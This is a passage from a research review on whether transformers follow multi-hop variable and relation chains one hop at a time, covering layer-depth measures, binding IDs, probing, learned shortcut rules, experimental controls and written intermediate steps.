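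Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer, without these aids, on 100,000 examples. It learned chains with k = 4 from a mixture of k = 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on k = 4. They measured only whether it succeeded, not which method it used. The lower bound depends on the hidden permutations, so it does not apply directly to chains given entirely in the prompt. But Wang and colleagues note that Sanford and colleagues also found k-hop induction hard to train without shorter chains in the data.

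For graphs, proofs about learning lag further behind. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer that searches a graph one written step at a time and uses extra layers to look ahead. With L ≥ 3 layers, it can look 1 + 2^{L−3} edges ahead, so two edges with three layers and nine with six. Their proof that training can produce a search algorithm covers only two-layer models, which lack this doubling look-ahead, and only specially chosen data.

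A curriculum can also make long chains much easier for an ordinary model to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The facts were in the training data, not in the prompt. With 500 people and 20 relations, the model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Three-hop questions took ten times as many examples, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many.

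Most of the extra training data is needed because there are so many possible questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. A curriculum that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the data needed for four-hop questions from a hundred times the original amount to five times. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little, unlike in Wang and colleagues' task.

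The model trained on the largest set of four-hop questions used sequential lookup. Yao and colleagues patched the vectors at the last position of the prompt, changing one intermediate person at a time. The first person mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in deeper layers. They also proved that, for a model of fixed size whose attention doesn't depend on the person in the question, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, k. The lower bound is k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of heads. For GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, with 16-bit numbers, that is less than a millionth of k, so the bound doesn't explain why this model needed several layers for four hops.

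A better explanation may be that doubling requires many more results in this task. In a prompt with assignments, joining two links produces one new link, which a single position can store. In Yao and colleagues' questions, the relations come before the person's name, so a model that joined "teacher of" and "instructor of" in advance would need the result for all 100 people the question could be about.

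The curriculum may also favour sequential lookup. Yao and colleagues found that the circuit for the first hop forms early and that later stages build the next hops on it. Their stages lengthen the chain by one hop at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues' stages double it. An experiment could train the same model on both schedules, with the whole chain in the prompt and too few layers to follow it one hop at a time. This would show whether the steps in the curriculum determine the method the model learns.

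## What happens layer by layer in pretrained language models

If a pretrained language model follows a chain one hop at a time, later hops should happen in later layers, and longer chains should use more layers. Yao and colleagues' small GPT-2 model worked this way, but they had trained it on multi-hop questions. In large models trained on general text, some studies find no sign of this pattern and others find a modest one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured.

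### Measures that stay flat as problems get harder

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much the computation changed at the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on those later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers did affect the token the model was predicting at that moment. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and does not compute results that later steps build on.

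To test whether longer chains move the work to later layers, they calculated a depth score:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, so d is the average layer number, weighted by this effect. The experiment used 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions about real-world facts, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The score d stayed flat as the number of hops or the difficulty increased.

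They also replaced a single token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the network that token still mattered. If a model calculates in steps, the numbers for the last step should matter until later layers than the other numbers do. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering at the same point. The pattern for a two-hop question was less clear.

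The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it can miss sequential lookup if a model performs all its hops at the last position before the answer. A real shift could also be too small to detect with 20 questions. If a hop took two of the 80 layers, a four-hop question would need only four more layers than a two-hop one. The MQuAKE facts also come from the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about lookup in a prompt.

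Not every model fit the pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and information was combined across tokens only from around layer 40. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems changed little beyond the last one or two tokens, so the pattern may come from pretraining and be hard to undo.

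In another experiment, they predicted the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the much shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. This may explain why, in Jin and colleagues' tests, the OLMo model with twice as many layers as the other followed chains no further. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models.

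Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family on HellaSwag (everyday language), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and AIME24 (contest mathematics). Their first measure compares the direction of each layer's addition with that of the residual stream. It gives the layer where additions switch from pointing against the stream, which erases something, to pointing along it, which strengthens what is already there. A second measure gives the layer where the difference between the logit lens's output and the model's final output has fallen to at most half its maximum.

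| Model | Layers | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Direction | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| | | Logit lens | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Direction | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | | Logit lens | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | Direction | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | | Logit lens | 60 | 57 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models do not use more depth for harder tasks. In these models, the direction measure is one to three layers later on mathematics than on HellaSwag, and three layers would be enough for a lookup or two. But it is no later on contest problems than on grade-school ones, and in the 32B model the logit lens measure shifts earlier instead. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measure is also unstable. For one 1.5B model, it gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

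### Family stories of two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues ran a more controlled test with their family stories, which have one-word answers. They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

Curth and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the final token. In every model, family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way up, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In almost all of them, the probability dipped in the last layers. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, which ranked the right word first for up to 50% of ten-hop stories in its middle layers but for only 10% at the output, where its top prediction was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they did not use the prompt format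 the model was trained on.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy stayed low and began to rise at the same layer for stories of every length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is some evidence that larger pretrained models need more layers for longer chains, but it is not conclusive. The lens shows when a word ranks above the alternatives, and a word with stronger support can do so at an earlier layer even if the model uses the same layers for short and long stories.

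Curth and colleagues then used activation patching much as Wu and colleagues did, but changed a relation instead of a number. They started with stories containing only brothers and sisters, replaced one relation with another, such as "father", and kept up to 30 stories per setting, using only those where the replacement changed the model's answer. In longer stories, information about the replacement generally left the changed word at an earlier layer and also began to reach the final token earlier. They conclude that models use more layers to mix information across tokens when chains are longer. When they repeated the test on stories with the full range of relations, the information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

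These shifts are towards earlier layers, whereas sequential lookup predicts that longer chains finish in later layers. Text length could explain part of the result. A word in a ten-hop story usually has more sentences after it than a word in a two-hop story, so more tokens can pick up its information. Adding sentences that are not part of the chain would separate the effect of length from that of the number of hops. The order in which relations reached the final token varied between models, although in most of them the last relation arrived last.

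The stories test more than lookup, because the model also has to combine relations. The published examples have no distractors and give the sentences in chain order, so a model could combine the relation words as they come without matching any names. It could also combine two neighbouring relations in the middle of the story before dealing with the rest. The layers at which a model resolves these stories are therefore only a rough guide to the layers it would need for an assignment program.

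Curth and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from those of Hu and colleagues. First, contest problems differ from everyday-language questions in far more than the number of steps, while the family stories vary the number of hops directly. Second, Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and most tokens in a worked solution don't need a long computation. If the solution spells out its steps, a harder problem can take more tokens without using extra layers for any of them.

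The results also depend on the measure. When Curth and colleagues applied the direction measure to their own stories, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent across pretrained model families, although the logit lens had shown clearer differences in some of the same models. Finding no difference with the direction measure is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same depth for every chain.

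### What fine-tuning on the stories changes

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, training them only to predict the answer word. They renamed the people Person1, Person2 and so on to stop the models from recognising a family by its names. In one version they fine-tuned all the weights, and in the other they trained only low-rank (LoRA) add-ons in the attention heads. Both versions learned to solve stories of up to ten hops, including ones with combinations of relations that were not in the training data.

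| | LoRA on attention | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer becomes readable | About the same layer as before, for all lengths | Earlier than before, but later for longer stories |
| Layers that mix information across tokens | About the same range as before | Many more |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

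Full fine-tuning destroyed GPT-2 Large's general language ability, as measured by perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), while LoRA left it almost unchanged. LoRA did more damage to the smaller Pythia models, perhaps because Curth and colleagues also applied it to the attention heads' output weights in those models.

Patching showed that the fine-tuned models combine relations while processing the story, before the question. Information about one relation moves into the vectors of later relation words and from there to the final token. The fully fine-tuned models do this over much more of the network. At their final token, information about the story's last relation arrives first and information about its first relation arrives last. Both versions start combining relations earlier and finish later when the chain is longer, which is clearer evidence of extra depth than the pretrained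 models gave.

Curth and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning may fail on longer stories because the model has learned to use all its layers for the lengths it trained on and has none left for longer ones. They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the model handles unfamiliar labels badly. A 15-hop story has more people than any story in training, so it probably contains labels such as Person14 that the model has never seen in a story, and a model that has lost its general language ability could struggle with them. Testing the model on short stories with high-numbered labels would show how much the labels contribute to the failure.

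LoRA's success at 15 hops is also less impressive than it sounds, because the longer stories contain a higher share of siblings, and adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer.

### How a model marks which value belongs to which name

Depth measures show roughly when a model works on a chain, but not how it performs a lookup. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They found that it does this by adding a matching label, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of both words:

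vector at the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at the value = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term in each sum represents the word itself, and the second is a label that marks the word as part of pair k. This label doesn't depend on which words are in the pair, whereas the labels in Wu and colleagues' small transformer identify variables by name.

If this description is right, swapping the labels on the two countries should make the model connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples and used it to make the swap in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the labels on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

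Labels from one task often work in another. In prompts with three people, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 80% with labels taken from a task about fruit and 88% with labels from the original task. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested used such labels, but in one question-answering task, the model connected names and values differently.

These experiments required only one lookup in the prompt, but the mechanism suggests why a second might be difficult. Suppose the program is `a = 5, b = a` and the question asks for `b`. The model finds `b`'s label and uses it to reach the `a` on the second line. That `a` carries the second pair's label, which does not lead to 5, so the model has to find the `a` on the first line, get the first pair's label and use it to reach 5. Each hop takes two dependent lookups, from name to label and from label to value, whereas an induction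 head needs only one lookup per hop once each name has been copied to the position of its value.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found two such lookups in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among things of its kind. It then answers in two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

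- The final token uses the IDs of the character and object in the question to find the matching drink's ID.
- It then uses the drink's ID to fetch the word itself.

In each lookback, the model keeps two copies of an ID. One is an address, kept beside the stored information, and the other is a pointer, kept where the model will use that information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information.

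To show that the final token holds an ID before it holds the drink, Prakash and colleagues patched in its vector from a second story. The right answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the second, where tea was the first drink mentioned. Patching at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story, which makes sense only if the vector held a pointer to "the first drink". Patching after layer 56 gave tea, so by then the vector held the word itself. The result was consistent across the 80 examples they tested.

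A single question about a story uses layers from about 34 to 56 of the model's 80. If a second hop repeated both steps and took as many layers, it would finish near layer 78, leaving too few layers for a third. This estimate of two hops is close to the two to four that many models manage on code, but the match could be a coincidence. The pointer stays in place for many layers before the model uses it, so a hop may need fewer layers. A model can also resolve some lines of a program before it reaches the question. The heads that fetch the first answer cannot run again in the same forward pass, so the model needs other heads in later layers that can do the same job.

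Pretraining may not reliably produce those extra heads. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, using a prompt about three people in which the model had to follow a link before retrieving a birth year. This ability barely emerged, and other wordings and answer formats made no real difference. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 81% on two-hop code in Jin and colleagues' tests, so the amount or kind of training data probably matters.

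### When the values of variables become readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) combined variable chains with arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. A typical problem is to find A given A=1+B and B=2+3. After three worked examples, the model writes B=2+3, B=5, A=1+5 and finally A=6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, and counted a value as readable once its probe predicted it correctly more than 90% of the time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

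| Equations in the prompt | Variable | Calculations needed | Best probe accuracy before the written steps | Where the value becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 0 | 100% | In the prompt |
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 1 | 51% | At the written B=5 |
| | A | 2 | 18% | At the written A=6 |
| A=2+3, B=1+A | A | 1 | 49% | At the written A=5 |
| | B | 2 | 22% | At the written B=6 |

Putting the definitions in a convenient order made almost no difference. In the last program, the model could have calculated A before reading the definition of B, but neither value was readable until the model wrote it out. All nine models tested on the A=1+B, B=2+3 version showed the same pattern. Patching Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Changing vectors in the written steps often changed the final answer, while changing those in the prompt had little effect.

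This evidence covers only what a model does when it can write out its steps. When Kudo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer immediately, it still got 77.8% of the A=1+B, B=2+3 problems right. The probes never reached the 90% threshold in that condition, although the model must have found the answer somehow.

A probe can miss information that is present, or score well on a value the model hasn't calculated. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in only one digit and showed that information about the digit was present at the last token of word problems, where an ordinary probe usually failed to read it. Even an irrelevant colour word left a trace, so a probe that seems to read a calculated value may be combining traces of the inputs.

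A readable value may also have no effect on the answer. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 onwards, the country was readable at the last token at least 92% of the time, but replacing that token's whole vector had no effect on the answer through layer 20. Replacing the vector at the city's name in layers 4 to 12 changed the answer in 82–84% of prompts, so using a probe at the last token to locate the intermediate result would have given the wrong position.

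Other work on how models recall facts from memory disagrees about how closely the order of the hops matches the order of the layers. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a finding by Biran and colleagues that models handle the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions such a strict division.

Shalev Merin also repeated the arithmetic test with immediate answers. If the model calculated B=5 at the end of B's equation and passed the result along, replacing the vectors at all five positions between there and the answer position should change the answer. With pairs of prompts chosen to isolate B's value, the answer changed in at most 0.3% of cases. Replacing the vector of one of the numbers in B's equation changed it in about 90% of cases. The model therefore seems to take the numbers almost directly from the equation. Based on a similar test,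 it might pass along a weak trace of the final answer, but not B's value by itself.

The model also forms its answer late. Replacing one of the two numbers in B's equation after layer 22 of 28 still changed the answer in 40–70% of pairs, but replacing it after layer 23 changed the answer in at most 2%. If the model starts adding only once the numbers arrive, it has few layers left to add 2 and 3 and then add 1. It may instead have memorised the answer to each combination of three single digits. Assignment chains without arithmetic rule out this kind of memorisation, because the links between names change between prompts.

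## When shortcuts stand in for following the chain

Even where a model can't memorise the answers, as in plain assignment programs, it can learn a rule that finds them from the layout of the prompt. The table gives five such rules. The two prompts in each row differ by a single line, and an arrow means that the item on its left refers to the item on its right.

| Rule | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
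| Position: give the number on line 1 | `a=4, b=7, c=a, c?` | `a=4, b=7, c=b, c?` (gives 4, not 7) |
| Frequency: give the commonest number | `a=4, b=7, c=4, d=a, d?` | `a=4, b=7, c=4, d=b, d?` (gives 4, not 7) |
| Unused value: give the only item that appears once | `p→q, q→t, p?` | `p→q, q→t, r→t, p?` (gives r, not t) |
| Chain ends: guess among the ends of the chains | `a=4, b=a, b?` | `a=4, b=a, c=7, b?` (right half the time) |
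| Line order: take each value from the line above | `a=4, b=7, c=b, d=c, d?` | `a=4, b=7, c=b, d=a, d?` (gives 7, not 4) |

Wu and colleagues' model never stopped using its position rule, and Guo and colleagues' small transformer guessed among five chain ends before it learned to look up names. A model can also exploit how often each answer appears across a whole test set. If 4 is the answer to a third of the questions, a model that always answers 4 scores 33%. The unused-value and line-order rules matter most in tasks that attach an operation to every hop, because there they can make a model look as if it had done a long calculation.

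### Adding up the numbers

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on chains of additions and subtractions. In one three-step problem, m=16-5, z=m-11 and b=z+22, and the model must find b. Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. Results are modulo 23, so a blind guess is right 4.3% of the time.

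The training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 calculation patterns for each length above one. Each pattern appeared with two sets of variable names. When trained with only one set, the model failed on familiar patterns with new names. Lin and colleagues also removed test problems whose opening steps matched a training pattern, so the model could not rely on remembered intermediate results.

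When the lines always followed the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven, although it had never seen problems that long.

Activation patching suggests that the model worked step by step. When Lin and colleagues changed the first number, the effect was strongest at the end of each line and moved steadily into deeper layers from one line to the next. They then changed numbers on the first two lines without changing the second result, for example from a=4+6, d=a+5 to a=4+1, d=a+10. Patches beyond the second line had little effect, so the model seems to compute later lines from that result rather than from the numbers behind it. A model that combined lines in pairs would also pass this second test, so the steady movement through the layers is better evidence that the model worked one step at a time.

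In another test, they limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of six tokens, the length of one line, the model could no longer solve five-step problems, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous line.

This is good evidence of serial computation but provides little evidence about lookup. Every line uses the variable from the line above and there are no distractors, so the model never has to match a name.

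Lin and colleagues then trained the model on shuffled lines, with up to five orders for each pattern. Accuracy fell to 87% on problems with three steps, 57% with four and 43% with five, even when the lines of the test problems were in their original order. Reversing or shuffling those lines changed the scores by no more than six points.

The errors depended mainly on whether a line subtracted a variable from a number. In the example above, a model can get the right answer by ignoring the variable names and adding and subtracting the numbers in order, since 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. If the second line is z=11-m, the same method gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23, but the right answer is still 22. About a third of five-step problems never subtract a variable. The model got 92% of those right in the original order, and they account for about 29 points of its 43% accuracy.

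The next table shows accuracy on five-step problems with shuffled lines, grouped by how many lines subtract a variable. All four models were trained on such problems.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer model, trained from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, with 20 times as many five-step patterns | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
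| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

The model trained from scratch is at chance with two or more subtracted variables, as it would be if it only combined the numbers without following the links between variables. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models have the same flaw, because they too do worst when every possible line subtracts a variable. But this shortcut would fail at the first subtracted variable, and the pretrained models mostly answer correctly with two. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every number that went into it, and when the lines are in random order, the variable names are the only way to tell which numbers those are. The pretrained models must therefore be following at least some of the links.

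The models may fail at four subtractions because such problems are rare in training. Only 1 in 256 five-step patterns subtracts a variable at all four possible lines, so 25,000 training patterns include about 100 of them. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on these problems rose from 8% to 44% with more training patterns.

Patching showed that the pretrained GPT-2 Medium used a mixture of methods on three-step problems. The vectors at a variable's position affected the answer only if a line subtracted that variable. Otherwise, the numbers seemed to go straight to the output.

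Four large models from 2024 also had trouble with subtracted variables when they had to answer immediately. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B three-step problems whose intermediate results all lay between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the lines. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them.

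The nine-step score is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o can follow nine hops. Without subtracted variables or distractors, the answer is just the sum of the signed numbers, which a model can add in any order. Lin and colleagues did not patch the large models, so the explanation for the models' errors is based only on accuracy.

### Counting minus signs

Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar shortcut in LEGO, where each clause either copies a variable or flips its sign. In the prompt a=+1; d=-c; b=-a; c=b, a model can find the value of d without following any links. Every variable except d appears twice, so d must be the end of the chain. There are two minus signs, an even number, so d is +1.

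BERT and ALBERT models trained from scratch on chains of 12 variables appeared to learn this rule first. Their accuracy improved on the last variable before it improved on most of the others, while it fell on a variable near the start of the chain that they had already learned. Later, accuracy on the last variable dropped, then rose again along with the rest, which suggests that the models stopped using the rule because it could not resolve variables in the middle of the chain. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from accuracy curves without intervening on the models, so they say only that the models were perhaps counting minus signs.

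To test whether the shortcut does lasting harm, they trained some models on the first five variables and the last one, and others on the first five alone. The first group had strictly more information but did worse on the sixth variable (BERT) or the seventh (ALBERT), which neither group had trained on. Training on the last variable made the shortcut useful but did not push the models to replace it.

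Pretrained versions of both models did not learn the last variable early. Zhang and colleagues suggest speed may be the reason, since pretrained BERT could already resolve the whole chain by the time a BERT trained from scratch had learned the shortcut. They attribute much of pretraining's general benefit on LEGO to two kinds of attention head, one linking identical tokens and the other linking neighbouring tokens. They trained two heads per layer of a new model to copy those attention patterns on random text. This model also seemed to avoid the shortcut, so having the parts of a lookup in place early may be enough to prevent it.

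The rule fails when the chain branches. In a=+1; b=-a; c=-a, b and c each appear only once and equal −1, but counting the two minus signs gives +1. The training data contained no branching chains.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, studied what happens when a model learns several LEGO tasks one after another. Each of their three tasks uses a different reflection symmetry of a triangle. Applying the same reflection twice restores the triangle, so all three tasks have the same structure as a sign change. They trained two models on chains of four variables, for 100 passes per task, and tested them on chains of up to six.

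ALBERT and BERT both learned the first task perfectly at the trained length. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, also handled longer chains, and it learned each new task faster than the last. BERT, which has separate weights for each layer, was near chance on the fifth and sixth variables and gained less from earlier tasks. In one of four runs, it failed to learn the later tasks at all. Both models forgot old tasks almost completely, but mixing in 1% of the old training data largely prevented this.

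The models had more trouble combining tasks. Redman and colleagues trained them on three tasks that shared one element, then tested them on chains that mixed elements from all three. A small ALBERT scored about 35% on the fifth variable, or nearly 60% when its training included old examples. It scored 85% when trained on mixed chains from the start. Adding chains that joined each new task to the earlier ones brought ALBERT close to that 85%, but did not bring BERT up to the level it reached when trained on mixed chains from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's shortcut had become entrenched.

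Redman and colleagues base their case for a shortcut on attention patterns. In small six-layer versions of the models, ALBERT's tokens attended mostly to the preceding clause, while in BERT's later layers all tokens attended to one token in the first clause. In Lin and colleagues' study, the subtracted variables predict which prompts models get wrong, but Redman and colleagues do not identify a similar rule for BERT. A model that properly followed four links but had never learned a fifth would also fail on longer chains. The results therefore show that BERT's solution transfers badly, but they are weaker evidence that it is a shortcut.

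### Parallel algorithms that do follow the chain

Pointer doubling also takes fewer steps than following the chain one hop at a time, but it uses every link, so it gives the right answer for any chain it has enough steps to cover. If we change c=b to c=t, doubling returns the value t leads to, while a position rule still returns the old number. Changing a link is therefore a better test for a shortcut than counting layers.

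The term "shortcut" can be confusing, because Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use it for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They study automata, machines that change state with each symbol they read. A solution must give the right state after every symbol, for every input of a given length, so their definition includes methods like doubling.

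The basic method treats each symbol as a function from old state to new state and combines neighbouring functions in pairs, which takes a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length. This would also work for Lin and colleagues' arithmetic, because each line turns x into x + c or c − x, and any two such lines combine into one of the same form.

Some automata need even fewer layers. A single layer can count minus signs, because attention can average over all the signs at once and the MLP can compute whether their number is odd. This always gives the correct value for the last variable of an unbranched LEGO chain. It becomes a shortcut in the sense used here when the prompt could contain a branch or a second chain, because the count doesn't take into account which clauses belong together.

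A model that fails on longer chains may have learned only part of a correct algorithm, so failure doesn't distinguish the two kinds of solution. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained often did badly on lengths absent from training. Saparov and colleagues (2024) offer a clearer case in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, because they also worked out what their models were doing. A six-layer model received the edges of a directed acyclic graph, along with a start node and a goal node, and had to name the next node on a path from start to goal.

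Saparov and colleagues generated the training graphs in different ways. Simple random graphs rarely need a search of more than a step or two, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. The researchers then designed a training set in which all search lengths were equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A model trained on this set was almost perfect on all their test graphs.

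To see how the model worked, they changed individual attention weights and measured the effect on the answer. They also used patching to find which nodes and positions each important attention step depended on. In most of the graphs they examined, the model's representation of each node held a set of nodes reachable from it, and attention merged these sets from layer to layer. A merge can double the distance covered, as in pointer doubling. The same analysis did not find this algorithm in an untrained model.

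But a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps succeeded only up to 14. Many of its merges did not join the largest sets available, probably because the training searches never required them to. So a model can follow the links in parallel and still fail on searches slightly longer than those it trained on.

Success on very long chains also needs careful interpretation. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to choose the next step of a proof in a single forward pass. In the hardest problems, two chains of equal length leave the same starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The training curriculum started with short searches and lengthened them by eight steps at a time. The model reached 98% accuracy on searches of 1 to 256 steps. Without the curriculum, it levelled off at about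 45%, close to the accuracy of choosing between two branches at random.

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so one hop per layer can't explain its average accuracy of 98%. A model that followed every search up to some length and guessed between two branches beyond it would need to reach about 246 steps to get that average. Giving both chains the same length rules out choosing the longer one as a shortcut. With the same amount of computation, training reached 128 steps with two branches but only 72 with three and 64 with four, though the vocabulary also grew faster in the runs with three and four branches. The model may have learned something like the merging algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found, but Huang and colleagues did not examine its layers or report changing single links, so it could instead have relied on a cue in the text.

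### Controls and the results that survive them

Each of the usual controls rules out some shortcuts and leaves others open:

- **Change only the queried variable.** A rule that ignores the question, such as a position or frequency rule, gives the same answer as before.
- **Balance the answer's position.** If the root value is equally likely to be on any line, always choosing the same line is no better than guessing.
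- **Add distractor chains of equal length.** This defeats rules that pick the longest chain, name the only number or add up every number. A model can still guess among the chain ends.
- **Shuffle the lines.** Taking each value from the line above no longer works. In a model with a causal mask, real lookup also becomes harder, so a drop in accuracy is not proof of a shortcut.
- **Test longer chains.** A rule that fits only the trained lengths will fail. Success is convincing only if the number of competing answers does not shrink as the chain grows.
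- **Patch intermediate values and links.** This shows whether the answer depends on the middle of the chain. Patching only the root value does not.

The table applies these controls to the main studies.

| Study | Controls | Main gap | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Distractors, patched root values | Answers often near the top | Hop-by-hop movement for up to three hops, if the answer is not on line 1 |
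| Guo and colleagues | Five chains of equal length | First hop always comes first, no patched links | Two-hop lookup, but not the method |
| Detkov and colleagues | Sixteen decoy chains, invented names | No look inside the models | Composition of facts in the prompt, and its decline with length |
| Lin and colleagues, fixed order | Longer chains, patched results | No distractors or shuffling | Step-by-step arithmetic, but not lookup by name |
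| Lin and colleagues, varied order | Shuffled lines, patched numbers | No distractors | Adding up numbers where no line subtracts a variable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shuffled clauses, longer chains | No distractors or patching | Harm from training on the last variable |
| Redman and colleagues | Shuffled clauses, longer chains | No distractors or patching | BERT's poor transfer, but not its cause |
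| Saparov and colleagues | Balanced graphs, patching, longer searches | Very small models | Parallel search within the trained range |
| Huang and colleagues | Distractor chain of equal length | No patching | Accuracy far beyond one hop per layer, but not the method |

Changing the question is the easiest of these controls, and it would be especially useful for Lin and colleagues' problems because their published examples all ask for the last variable in the chain. If the three-step example asked for z instead of b, without changing any of its lines, the 22 on the last line would no longer affect the answer. The right answer would be 0, but a model that adds up all the numbers would still answer 22.

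## What changes when a model gets more serial computation

If a model fails on four-hop chains because it runs out of serial steps, it should do better with more of them. Researchers can add steps by letting the model write out intermediate results or by running its layers more than once in a forward pass. They can also add meaningless tokens to the prompt, which provide more computation but no more serial steps. Comparing these changes tests for a depth limit more directly than measuring how accuracy falls on longer chains.

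### Splitting the chain into written steps

A model that can write out its steps turns a k-hop problem into k one-hop problems. In the six-line program from the first section, it writes "j", then "m", then "2", and each forward pass looks up the newest name. Each lookup needs only the two layers of an induction head, no matter how long the chain is.

Errors should also build up more slowly. Each pass repeats the same easy step, so a model that gets 99.9% of single hops right would complete about 90% of 100-hop chains. Kimi's direct answers on Wikidata chains went wrong at far fewer hops.

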